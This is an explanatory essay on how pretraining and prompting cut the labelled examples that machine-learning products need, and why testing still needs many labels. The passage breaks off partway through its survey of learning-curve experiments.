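# How falling data requirements in machine learning change who can build software

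## Labelled data and the claim that products need less of it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. For most of the field's commercial history, the examples that mattered were labelled, meaning that each input came with the answer the system should give, such as a photo marked "defective" or an email marked "complaint". People have to supply those answers, usually one at a time, so labels are slow and expensive to get. Around 2016, a team that wanted a useful product expected to need at least thousands of labels, and sometimes millions. Many tasks now need a few dozen, and some need none. The drop may well mean that far more people can now build AI-enabled products, meaning software in which a trained model does part of the work for the user, but that conclusion depends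 on several intermediate steps, any of which could fail.

### One task, built four ways

Suppose a company wants software that separates complaints from other customer messages. For *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media*, Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras (2019) collected 1,971 tweets to 93 customer-service accounts, and two people labelled every one. The researchers used a definition from linguistics, in which a complaint describes a state of affairs that breaches the writer's favourable expectation. A polite note that a necklace ordered over a week ago has not arrived therefore counts as a complaint, but "You suck" does not, because it doesn't point to a broken expectation. The researchers then added 1,478 randomly sampled tweets, for a total of 3,449.

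Training from scratch means setting a model's numbers, its weights, from such examples alone. The simplest of the 2019 classifiers turns a tweet into a list of scores *x*₁, *x*₂, …, one for each of 2,641 words, and computes

$$p(\text{complaint}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

where each *w* is the weight of one word and *b* is a constant. Training compares *p* with the label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer likelier, and goes round the whole set again until the improvement stops. Words like "still" and "working" turn up more in complaints, and "thank" and "love" turn up more elsewhere, so the weights come to reflect that. The trouble is that such a model has nothing to go on for a word it has never met in a labelled tweet. It may have seen "refund" a hundred times and still be helpless before "reimburse". Covering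 all the ways in which people complain takes a lot of labels.

Pretraining trains a model on a huge general collection of text, typically to predict the next word. Nobody has to label the text, because it contains the words to be predicted. The resulting model already treats "refund" and "reimburse" as similar in meaning, so the company's labels only have to show which distinction it cares about.

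A builder can then use the pretrained model in several ways. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, defines three of them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing the training on labelled complaints. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The builder pastes some labelled messages into the model's input and adds the new message, and the model continues the pattern. Zero-shot prompting gives the model a description of the task but no examples. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples for few-shot prompting because no more would fit into the model's input.

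The complaint tweets allow a fairly direct comparison. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of eleven real classification tasks, released 50 of the 3,449 tweets with labels and kept the other 3,399 as a test set, labelled examples used only to measure how well a system works. Both groups of researchers scored systems by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged messages that really are complaints) with recall *R* (the share of complaints that get flagged) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here averaged over the two categories and put on a scale of 100. The 2019 classifiers, trained on about 3,100 labelled tweets in each run, scored 77 to 79. An older method trained from scratch on the 50 tweets scored 62.5, while GPT-3, with prompt examples drawn from the same 50, scored 82.1. Because the splits differ, GPT-3's three-point lead over the 2019 classifiers is weak evidence that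 it is more accurate, but the splits are unlikely to explain how it reached a comparable score with about a sixtieth of the labels.

With a description and no examples, GPT-3 scored 29.0, which is worse than always giving the more common answer (39.1). So in 2021 this task still took fifty labelled examples, not zero. GPT-3 also did better on complaints than it did overall. Across all eleven tasks, it averaged 62.7 with examples, against 73.5 for crowd workers, and it scored only 29.9 on sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories.

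### How far the number fell, and when

The usual reference point for older expectations about labelled data is the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Their rule of thumb was that a deep-learning system trained on labels would reach acceptable performance with around 5,000 labelled examples per category, and would match or exceed human performance with a dataset of at least 10 million examples. By that rule, a complaint sorter with two categories would need around 10,000 labelled messages to perform acceptably.

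The idea that AI needed "millions" of examples owes much to ImageNet, the photo collection behind the best-known contest in image recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories. That was too many for a small group to label, so the organisers paid crowds of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The subset for the 2012 contest had 1,431,167 images in 1,000 categories, or about 1,400 per category, well short of the 5,000 in what the textbook called a rough rule. Yet by 2016 the best networks in the contest included the right category among their first five guesses for all but 3.6% of images.

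The need for labelled data fell for images before it fell for text. In his December 2017 post *How many images do you need to train a neural network?*, the engineer Pete Warden wrote from personal experience that a network already trained on photographs could usually learn new classes from ten or twenty examples each if they resembled its training images, but that X-rays or satellite pictures would take many more. By 2019 pretrained models had reduced the requirement for some language tasks to tens of thousands of labels, about 40,000 in one experiment, and in 2020 Brown and colleagues still described fine-tuning as requiring "thousands or tens of thousands of examples". Few-shot prompting then reduced the number to dozens for some tasks.

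Describing this history as a single fall from millions of labels to tens of thousands to dozens combines different problems. The millions were for training image recognition from scratch with a thousand categories, and the tens of thousands were for fine-tuning language models. The complaint tweets, for which the number of labels fell from about 3,100 to 50 in two years, are a more modest but more trustworthy example.

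Using no labelled examples became a serious option more recently. Since September 2026, companies have been able to buy access to typed decision models, which take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer. In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, Weisser and Lukassen (2026) tested 16 of these models on 317 labelled rows of chatbot messages, asking whether the customer meant to leave the company, a task similar to sorting complaints. With no labelled examples, the best six reached F1 scores of 93 to 95, as did the best ordinary language model. Two classifiers trained on the labelled rows scored 62 and 65, but they were about as simple as classifiers get, so the comparison was uneven. The messages had also been public since 2018, and some of the models may have been pretrained on them.

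Weisser and Lukassen wrote the labelling rule into the question, and that detail matters. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the predictors in 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, a typed decision model given only each task's written definitions. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original researchers had trained their method on their own labels. It most often fell short because the annotators had followed a convention that the label's name did not reveal. For example, they did not count "You suck" as a complaint, though nothing in the word "complaint" rules it out. Fine-tuning an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify) on 500 labelled examples closed a median 97% of the gap to the published methods. "None" is therefore a fair description of the labelled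 data needed for categories that mean what their names suggest, but labels still improve accuracy on a company's private distinctions.

### Ng's letter

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the computer-vision company Landing AI, made the clearest statement of the general claim in *Building AI Systems No Longer Requires Much Data*, a letter to his newsletter's readers dated 24 May 2023. Ng recalls that ten years earlier he had been a leading advocate of scaling up data, a position he does not retract. Pretraining still uses enormous amounts of text or images, he explains, but these can be unlabelled and general, and the builder of a particular product starts with the pretrained model. To sort texts by sentiment, that builder can fine-tune the model with "dozens or even fewer examples", put a handful into a prompt, or just describe the task. Ng adds that Landing AI's customers had been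 building vision systems from dozens of labelled images for years.

He makes one large exception, for structured data, meaning tables of rows and columns such as sales records. However, *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) reports that untrained language models were coming close to a specialised table model that had 16 labelled examples.

Ng was describing his own customers, and Landing AI sells tools to them. Anthropic has a similar interest in *Ticket routing*, its guide to sorting support requests with its Claude models, where it promises good classification from "a few dozen labeled examples". The numbers are consistent with the independent experiments, so there is no particular reason to distrust them. But the guide also lists what a builder needs before starting, including a Python toolkit, familiarity with the ticketing system and a sample of past tickets for testing. An earlier version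 of the guide puts support, feedback and complaints in a single category, which is sensible for a help desk but couldn't be inferred from the word "complaint".

Ng goes further than Anthropic on testing. He suggests in his letter that teams can now launch products quickly, "perhaps without even bothering to collect and use a test set". Labels are used both to train a system and to test it, and pretraining reduces the need for training labels without obviously reducing the need for test labels. Weisser and Lukassen found that typed decision models' F1 scores on the chatbot messages ranged from 73 to 95, which they could measure only because they had labelled rows. A company that picked one of these models without labelled data would not know whether its choice was near the top or the bottom of that range.

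Ng claims that small datasets are enough for viable systems, that products will arrive faster, and that there will be more applications. He does not say that more people will be able to build them. Readers could easily infer this, but whether it is true depends on which people they mean.

### Who counts as a builder

The word "builder" covers people in different positions. *Model developers* pretrain models. *Model adapters* fine-tune models that others have pretrained. *Application developers* write software that sends inputs to a model and uses its output. *Non-programmer builders* get software made by describing it in ordinary language, now usually to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code.

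The market for typed decision models includes most of these roles, though one company can fill several. Qwen, the model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, pretrains open-weight language models. Cloudflare and Baseten fine-tuned some of them into decision models called Clef and Mammoth-1. A telecom firm that wants to identify customers who are likely to leave can have a programmer or a coding agent connect its chatbot to one of these decision models.

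Needing fewer labels helps these groups unequally. Model developers benefit little because they still have to gather enormous general datasets. People who adapt existing models can work with hundreds of examples where they once needed tens of thousands, and application developers can often skip training. For non-programmers who want to build software, the number of labels was probably never the first obstacle, because they also could not have written the surrounding software, such as the code that connects a classifier to an inbox.

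### From fewer labels to more products

If products need fewer labels, as Ng claims, they should cost less to build, which would let more people build them and lead to more products that people use.

Needing fewer labels does seem to reduce the cost of labelling. Alex and colleagues chose 50 examples per task because, in their experience with users of the research tool Elicit, that was roughly how many people were willing to label. Almost no one would use a method that required them to label 10,000. But a fee for every message can offset some of the saving. In the chatbot study, the best general language model cost about 68 US cents per 1,000 decisions and Jev about 2 cents, while the trained classifiers ran on a laptop for no fee. For a million messages, the fees would be roughly $680 and $19, which are small sums for a company. It is less clear whether labelling was ever a large share of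 a product's total cost, which also includes connecting the system, checking it and maintaining it.

It is less certain that lower costs let more people build products, because working with less data used to require more skill. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville observed in 2016 that the skill needed to get good results falls as the amount of training data rises. Ng made much the same point to Axios in *Small, narrow — and revolutionary AI* (2018), saying that working with small data takes "a much more skilled team". On that view, building a product from fifty examples was a job for specialists, and a shift to small datasets would have reduced the number of people able to build one. Pretrained models may have removed this trade-off by including the specialists' work in something anyone can rent. They may also have shifted part of the skill to writing down what counts as a complaint and noticing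 when the system gets it wrong.

A stronger version of the argument applies when labels are impossible to get, not just expensive. In an earlier letter, *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 4*, Ng describes a factory that wants to detect scratches on smartphones. No manufacturer has made a million scratched phones to photograph, so the system has to work from 100 images or even 10. He told Fortune (2022) that training from much smaller datasets was one of the keys to spreading AI beyond the online giants. If he is right, the effect should show up more among manufacturers and hospitals than among people who were already writing apps.

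The last step, from people being able to build software to products being in use, needs its own evidence, because people often build software that nobody uses. It is also hard to isolate the cause from counts of developers and apps, because coding agents spread during the same years in which label requirements fell. Those agents would have brought in new builders even if every classifier still needed 10,000 examples. Cases where a builder already had the programmers and lacked only the labels, such as Ng's smartphone factory, could separate the two effects.

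## Theory of how many examples are needed to train and to test

Pretraining reduces the number of labels a builder needs for training because the model has already learned most of what the task requires. The number needed for testing depends on how often the system fails and how precisely the builder wants to measure that failure rate, not on the model's size or how it was trained.

### What the labels have to settle

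A neural network processes a customer's message in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and by the end the message has become a fixed-length list of numbers, called its features. The smaller version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produces 768 features. A final layer then weighs the features and picks a category. Each message can be pictured as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where the final layer is a flat boundary with complaints on one side and everything else on the other.

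A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, which scatter the points representing messages more or less arbitrarily, so it has to learn from the labels both how to arrange the points and where to place the boundary between classes. A pretrained model has already learned to put messages about a "refund" close to messages about being "reimbursed", because similar words surround both terms in ordinary text. One label then indicates the class of many nearby messages, so the model needs labels only to place the boundary.

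Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, counted 109 million weights in the smaller version of BERT and 1,536 in the final layer that a typical two-category task adds. Classical theory suggests that the number of labels needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If so, training only the final layer on frozen features (features that training leaves unchanged) would take about 70,000 times fewer labels than training the whole model.

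That turns out not to be true. Radiya-Dixit and Wang tested it on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences paraphrase each other. With BERT frozen, the system answered "paraphrase" every time in all ten runs, for an F1 score of 81.2. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 89.4. So BERT's original features did not place paraphrases on one side of a flat boundary, and training had to rearrange those features.

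Fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, though. Across eight language tasks, the angle between pretrained and fine-tuned weights was at most 0.027, on a scale where two unrelated sets of weights are 0.5 apart. BERT even reached an F1 of 91.3 on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, when Radiya-Dixit and Wang set 1.3% of its pretrained weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. When they shuffled the pretrained weights first, the same method scored 81.2, no better than always answering "paraphrase". This control is the most convincing part of the study, because shuffling changed only the order of the weights. The saving must therefore come from the structure that pretraining had built and not from the network's size.

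How much adjusting does a task need, then? Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured it by giving the model a small number of dials, each of which moves all the weights together in a fixed random pattern:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d$$

Here *θ*₀ stands for the pretrained weights, *θ*_d for the settings of the *d* dials, and *P* for the random pattern that spreads those settings over hundreds of millions of weights. Training adjusted only the dials. The researchers looked for the smallest *d* that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT, 207 dials were enough on MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples. The smaller version of BERT needed 1,608. The target is lenient, since if ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% is enough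 to pass. The 207 dials therefore do not capture the whole task, but they are very few compared with the model's hundreds of millions of weights.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model and measured every 10,000 steps how many dials, or adjustable values, six tasks required. The number kept falling as pretraining continued, even though the pretraining included none of the tasks' data. Larger models generally needed fewer dials too. Both trends would be expected if pretraining reduces how much a model has to learn from labeled examples.

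*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) makes the same point more formally. It considers a pretrained model with a gap in the middle, which a small adapter fills. For example, a model that has learned to recognise beds in photographs might now have to recognise them in drawings. If the drawings' features differ from the photographs' only by a rotation and a shift, the new examples have to fix only the rotation and shift, which takes far fewer of them than learning what a bed looks like. The paper proves that more pretraining makes the error fall faster with each new example, provided that the necessary adapter gets simpler as pretraining grows. Earlier theory treated the benefit of pretraining as a separate term, so more pretraining never changed how fast the error fell. The paper's experiments with image networks and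 language models support the assumption about the adapter, but it may not hold for a particular company's task.

### Why the classical formulas ask for too much

The theory of sample sizes is much older than pretraining. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, trace its central theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. The theory assumes that the training examples and all future inputs are independent draws from the same source. A model's true error is its chance of getting a fresh draw wrong, and its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. A model can have a low training error by luck. This is more likely with a more flexible class of models, so a builder needs more labels before trusting the training error.

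One of the simplest formulas of this kind appears in a paper by Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of labelled examples. Before seeing them, someone has to divide a total weight of 1 among all the models that training could produce, and *P* is the share that went to the model it did produce. The less anyone expected that model, the larger ln(1/*P*) becomes and the more labels the formula requires.

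If all settings of BERT's 109 million weights get equal shares and each weight takes up 32 bits, ln(1/*P*) is about 2.4 billion. A builder would then need about 480 billion labelled examples to bring the square root down to 0.05, so that the true error exceeds the training error by at most five points. With 207 dials of 32 bits each, the requirement drops to about 920,000. That is half a million times fewer, because far fewer values have to be learned from the labels, but it is still some 250 times the size of MRPC, on which fine-tuning works well.

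The formulas are loose because they allow for bad luck that rarely occurs in practice. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a network of 1.6 million weights and a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Trained with the right labels, the network classified every training image correctly and 89% of new ones. Trained with random labels, the same network again got every training image right, by memorising them, but only about 10% of new ones, which is chance. A formula based only on the network's flexibility must give the same answer in both cases, so it has to be loose enough to cover the random labels and can't usefully predict how well the network does with the right ones.

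Wilson doesn't find this very mysterious. The shares don't have to be equal, and if simpler models (those that compress into a small file) get larger shares, the formula gives useful answers even for big networks. He cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error for a network with millions of weights on the same ten-category photographs. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends meaningful guarantees to language models with up to 70 billion weights. Earlier ones had covered only compressed variants of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a guarantee that relies on compression covers the compressed copy, not necessarily the model people use.

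Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a deeper objection. The classical theorems connect good performance on new data to the simplicity of a whole class of models. Calling one particular model simple, they argue, adds a substantive assumption, because no theorem shows that simple models will be accurate. They seem right that the explanation is incomplete. The gap is arguably narrower for someone who starts from a pretrained model, since the preference for some models over others then comes from an enormous amount of real text as well as a taste for simplicity. But a company can't use either side's argument to work out whether it needs 50 labels or 5,000. For that, people measure learning curves, which plot a system's performance against the number of labels it was trained on.

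### Prompting as choosing a task

Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights, so the account of fitting does not directly apply. It is more natural to think of the examples as selecting the task the builder wants from the many the model can already do.

A toy calculation shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose pretraining has left a model able to sort messages into two groups in a million different ways, one of which is the company's. Each labelled example eliminates every way of sorting that gets it wrong. If each example eliminates half of the remaining ways, 20 examples leave about one, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. In Wilson's formula, ln(1/*P*) is now about 14 instead of 2.4 billion.

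Real candidates are harder to separate. Two ways of sorting that disagree on one message in a hundred will agree on most sets of 20 examples, and a builder would have to label about a hundred random messages, on average, to find one that tells them apart. This may be why private conventions cause so much trouble. Few messages depend on whether "You suck" counts as a complaint, so a builder would need many random examples to settle the question, but could settle it immediately with one sentence in the instructions.

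GPT-3's results on the complaint tweets fit the selection account fairly well. It failed with only a description of the task but did well with labelled examples, and a few dozen tweets can hardly have taught it how English speakers complain. Its poor result on the 77 categories of banking queries fits too, since 50 examples cannot include one from every category. But "selection" is probably too narrow a term. Fukuchi and colleagues cite theoretical work on models that estimate a regression from the examples in their input, which is closer to learning something new than to selecting an existing ability. The practical limit is similar either way, because the builder still has to collect labels for fine-tuning if pretraining has not supplied the ability or the means to work it out from a page of examples.

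### A formula for what pretraining is worth

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, proposed a way to measure the saving. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, and others had first been trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. The researchers measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

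They then asked how much more Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to reach the pretrained model's loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, *D*_T. Where Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{0.18}\,N^{0.38}, \qquad k = 1.9 \times 10^4$$

*D*_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode its vocabulary and word positions. Data is "scarce" when it is at most a tenth of what a model of that size would need to come within 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited data.

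Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. The second factor is about 9.7 and the third about 774, so

$$D_T \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 142 \text{ million characters}$$

Pretraining on text was therefore equivalent to about 475 times the Python data used for fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for the same case from the measured curves, so the formula is accurate here only to within a factor of about two.

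If the model gets ten times as much Python, 3 million characters, *D*_T rises only by half, to about 215 million, because the exponent is 0.18. The multiplier therefore falls from 475 to 72. Pretraining is worth a nearly fixed amount of Python, so it helps most when task data are scarcest. It can even hurt. When the researchers fine-tuned their smallest models on very large amounts of Python, the pretrained ones did worse than those trained from scratch, as if the new data could not fully undo the effect of the earlier training on the weights.

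Under the formula, a model gains about as much from being ten times as large as from having a hundred times as much fine-tuning data, which favours builders who can rent a large model over those who have a large private dataset. The pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, *k* changed to 2.1 × 10⁵ and the exponent on *D*_F to 0.096, which raises the multiplier in the worked example from 475 to about 1,800.

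Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to few-shot prompting. They estimated that, for a model the size of GPT-3 pretrained only on text, the pretraining was equivalent to 370 million characters of Python when the model had trained on almost no Python, and that 300 characters of examples multiplied this amount by 2.8. The estimate is speculative, as they say, because it extrapolates two orders of magnitude above their largest models and five below their smallest datasets, and treats text in a prompt as equivalent to text used for training.

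A more basic reservation is that the experiment used no labels. The models predicted raw code, and the data was measured in characters, so the result does not show that a complaint sorter needs 475 times fewer labelled messages. The pattern might carry over, with a large benefit when examples are few that shrinks as they accumulate.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The power-law shape has held up reasonably well for language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion weights for translation and summarisation, and loss again fell as a power of the number of fine-tuning examples. Enlarging the model usually helped more than pretraining it on more data, consistent with the 2021 formula's emphasis on size. Updating all the weights depended more on having a lot of data than training a small add-on did. With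 only a few thousand examples, the best method was to leave the model unchanged and train a short sequence of numbers placed in front of its input.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, changed the formula in order to ask whether enough pretraining could make task data unnecessary. His version is

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* the amount of fine-tuning data and *E* the loss that no model can avoid. As *p* grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes but *G*, the transfer gap, stays. Only task data can reduce what is left. Barnett fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights from 15 stages of its pretraining and estimated *G* at 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. That makes sense, because no amount of reading about the real world reveals facts about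 people who don't exist. A company's internal rules are presumably more like the encyclopedia than like the mathematics papers. The remaining loss also shrinks slowly: by Barnett's fitted exponent, halving it for the encyclopedia would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data. He used a single model size and very small fine-tuning sets, so the ranking of the datasets is more trustworthy than the numbers.

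*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026), the most direct check outside language, fitted the 2021 formula to six tasks that use recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fine-tuning a pretrained model saved data on all six, which supports the general claim, but the exponent on *D*_F, 0.18 for Python, ranged from 0.42 to 2.59. An exponent above 1 means that the multiplier grows as task data accumulate, the opposite of the 2021 pattern. The paper reports three such tasks, all close to what the model had learned in pretraining. Smaller models also saved relatively more, again reversing the earlier result. These fits come from an appendix and a single family of models, so they don't overturn the finding for text. But they suggest that its constants, and perhaps the claim that scarcity always brings the largest multiplier, hold only for particular kinds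 of data.

Pretraining also has mixed results on other scientific data. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), its advantage grew steadily as labelled molecules became scarcer, but too much pretraining often left the model worse than one that had none. In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026), on particle physics, most pretraining methods stopped benefiting from more pretraining data when task labels were few. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) compared pretrained and untrained copies of several models on electrical signals from muscles, and the average effect of pretraining ranged from a loss of 10.5 points of accuracy to a gain of 16.1, depending on the model. Pretraining reliably reduces the number of labelled examples needed for ordinary text, but a builder who works with unusual sensors has to test whether it helps.

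Even for text, a lower loss does not always bring a predictable improvement in task performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance followed a predictable straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. The transfer formula is better used to explain why label requirements fell than to calculate how many labels a new project will need.

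### Why testing gets no such saving

Alex and colleagues kept nearly all of the labelled complaint tweets for testing. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed for training by shrinking ln(1/*P*) in Wilson's formula, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for testing. The model is already fixed during a test and gets all the weight in the formula, so *P* is 1 and ln(1/*P*) is 0. Only ln(1/*δ*) is left, and it depends on how sure the builder wants to be. For the same level of confidence, a model with 70 billion parameters needs as many test examples as a classifier that counts words.

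The simplest case is a system that passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 0.1%, or one failure per thousand messages, takes about 3,000 tests with no failures.

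Most systems do fail some tests, and then the question is how far the measured accuracy might be from the true one. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

which comes to about 6 points for 100 tests. A measured 90% could easily be 84% or 96%. Because of the square root, cutting the margin to a third takes nine times as many tests, and a margin of 2 points needs about 860.

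Comparing two versions costs more still, because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose that a company wants to know whether a new version, at 92%, really beats the old one, at 90%. It tests each on its own random sample, it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of tests for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.92 \times 0.08)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}200$$

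or about 6,400 labels in all. Better models make this harder. Detecting that a new version has halved the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 tests per version, but detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700, because failures are now so rare that most tests reveal nothing.

These numbers apply separately to each thing the builder wants to measure. If one message in twenty is a complaint, a company has to look through about 2,000 random messages to find 100 complaints and check how many its system missed. If a builder tries 16 models on the same test set and keeps the best, some of the winner's score is probably luck. In the formula, *P* becomes 1/16, and the number of test examples needed to guarantee the winner's accuracy to within 5 points rises from about 600 to about 1,150. The same applies to trying 16 wordings of a prompt.

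Given this arithmetic, Ng's suggestion that teams might launch without a test set is not absurd. A builder learns the most from the first few tests, and even 20 without a failure rule out a failure rate much above 14%. That may be plenty for a tool that sorts customer emails by urgency when a person reads all of them anyway, but it is far from enough for a system that rejects insurance claims. So the number of labels a product needs now depends less on how hard the task is to learn and more on how much harm a mistake does.

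### Cheaper ways to test

Builders have several ways to reduce the burden, and the best of them is to run both versions on the same examples. Only the cases on which the versions differ then carry any information. Let *b* be the share of cases that only the new version gets right, and *c* the share that only the old one does. The number of labels for the same comparison is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left(b + c - (b-c)^2\right)}{(b-c)^2}$$

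If the new version fixes 3% of cases and breaks 1%, this takes about 780 labels, compared with 6,400 for separate samples. If it fixes 2% and breaks none, about 390 are enough. The reduction depends on the two versions making mostly the same mistakes, which is likely after a small change to a prompt and less likely after a switch to another company's model. If their mistakes are unrelated, the number rises to 3,200, which is still half of 6,400 because each label is used to test both versions. Pairing helps the company find out which version is better, but it doesn't improve the estimate of how often either one fails.

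A language model can also write thousands of test messages, with answers, for almost nothing. These tests are good for finding failures, particularly when the builder knows what to look for, such as sarcasm or a complaint buried in a thank-you note, but bad for measuring how often failures happen. The rule of three assumes that the tests are random draws from the messages the system will meet, so 3,000 passes on invented messages only limit the failure rate for invented messages. The model's answers can also be wrong. If 5% of them are wrong at random, a two-category system with a true accuracy of 90% will score 86% however many tests the builder runs. Random errors still leave the better version of a system ahead, but errors shared by the system and the model that marks it are worse because the test can't reveal them. If both wrongly count "You suck" as a complaint, for example, the system's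 answer will be marked correct. A person can check the marking, but showing that it is wrong less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 human labels, as many as the builder was trying to avoid collecting.

The remaining option is to release the product and monitor it. Real messages are the right ones to test on, they arrive free, and monitoring is the only one of these methods that can detect a change in what customers write about. But the messages still arrive without labels. Customers may protest when the system wrongly treats a friendly note as a complaint, but a missed complaint sits unread, so someone has to check a random sample. Checking 3,000 messages at 100 a day takes a month. A product that handles 10,000 messages a day will have processed 300,000 by then, and if its failure rate is really 3%, it will have gotten about 9,000 wrong.

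This problem is hardest for Ng's smartphone factory. Suppose it has 100 photographs of scratched phones and uses all of them for testing. Even with a perfect score, the system could still miss 3% of scratches, and no photographs would be left to train it on.

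## Experiments that measure how many labels text, image and speech tasks need

A factory needs to know how much each extra training photograph would improve accuracy before it can sensibly divide its 100 photographs of scratched phones between training and testing. Researchers measure that improvement with learning curves.

### How to measure a learning curve

A researcher sets aside a fixed test set, draws a small random sample from the remaining labelled examples, trains a model on the sample and records its score on the test set. The researcher then repeats this with larger and larger samples. The sample sizes, such as 50, 100, 200 and 500, usually grow by a roughly constant factor, because adding 50 labels helps a model trained on 50 far more than one trained on 5,000. Each size needs several runs with different samples, because a high score from a single run could be due to a lucky sample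 rather than a good method.

Running a second method on the same samples gives a second curve. The vertical distance between the curves at a fixed number of labels is the difference in accuracy. Claims that a method needs "ten times less data" refer to the horizontal distance, which is the number of labels saved at a fixed accuracy.

The number of labels a task needs depends heavily on the target score. Because learning curves flatten, a target one point below the plateau can take many times as many labels as a target five points below it. The same curve could therefore support a claim that 300 labels are enough or a claim that the task needs 40,000.

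### Text, 2018 to 2021

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, pretrained a language model to predict words in 28,595 Wikipedia articles. They then trained it the same way on text from the new task, which requires no labels, and finally fine-tuned it on labelled examples. With 100 labels, it sorted film reviews into positive and negative as accurately as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. With 100 labels for sorting news stories into four topics, it matched a model trained from scratch on 2,000. When it also trained on tens of thousands of unlabelled texts of the same kind, 100 labels were enough to match training from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews or 5,000 labelled news stories.

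The largest of these savings, the factor of 100 quoted in the paper's abstract, required 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. A company with a large archive of old emails might manage something similar, but one without unlabelled text can expect a factor closer to ten or twenty. The benefit of pretraining shrinks as the number of labels grows. On the full set of film reviews, it reduced the error only from 5.6% to 5.0%, roughly as the transfer scaling law would suggest.

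A year later, *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) reported much less encouraging results. BERT and an older pretrained model, ELMo, each needed about 40,000 fine-tuning examples to come close to their best scores on two tasks, SQuAD and MNLI. SQuAD involves finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and MNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers considered 40,000 "a surprisingly high number". Pretraining was still essential. With SQuAD's whole training set of almost 90,000 examples, BERT reached an F1 score of 86.5, while a network with the same design but no pretraining reached only 14.9.

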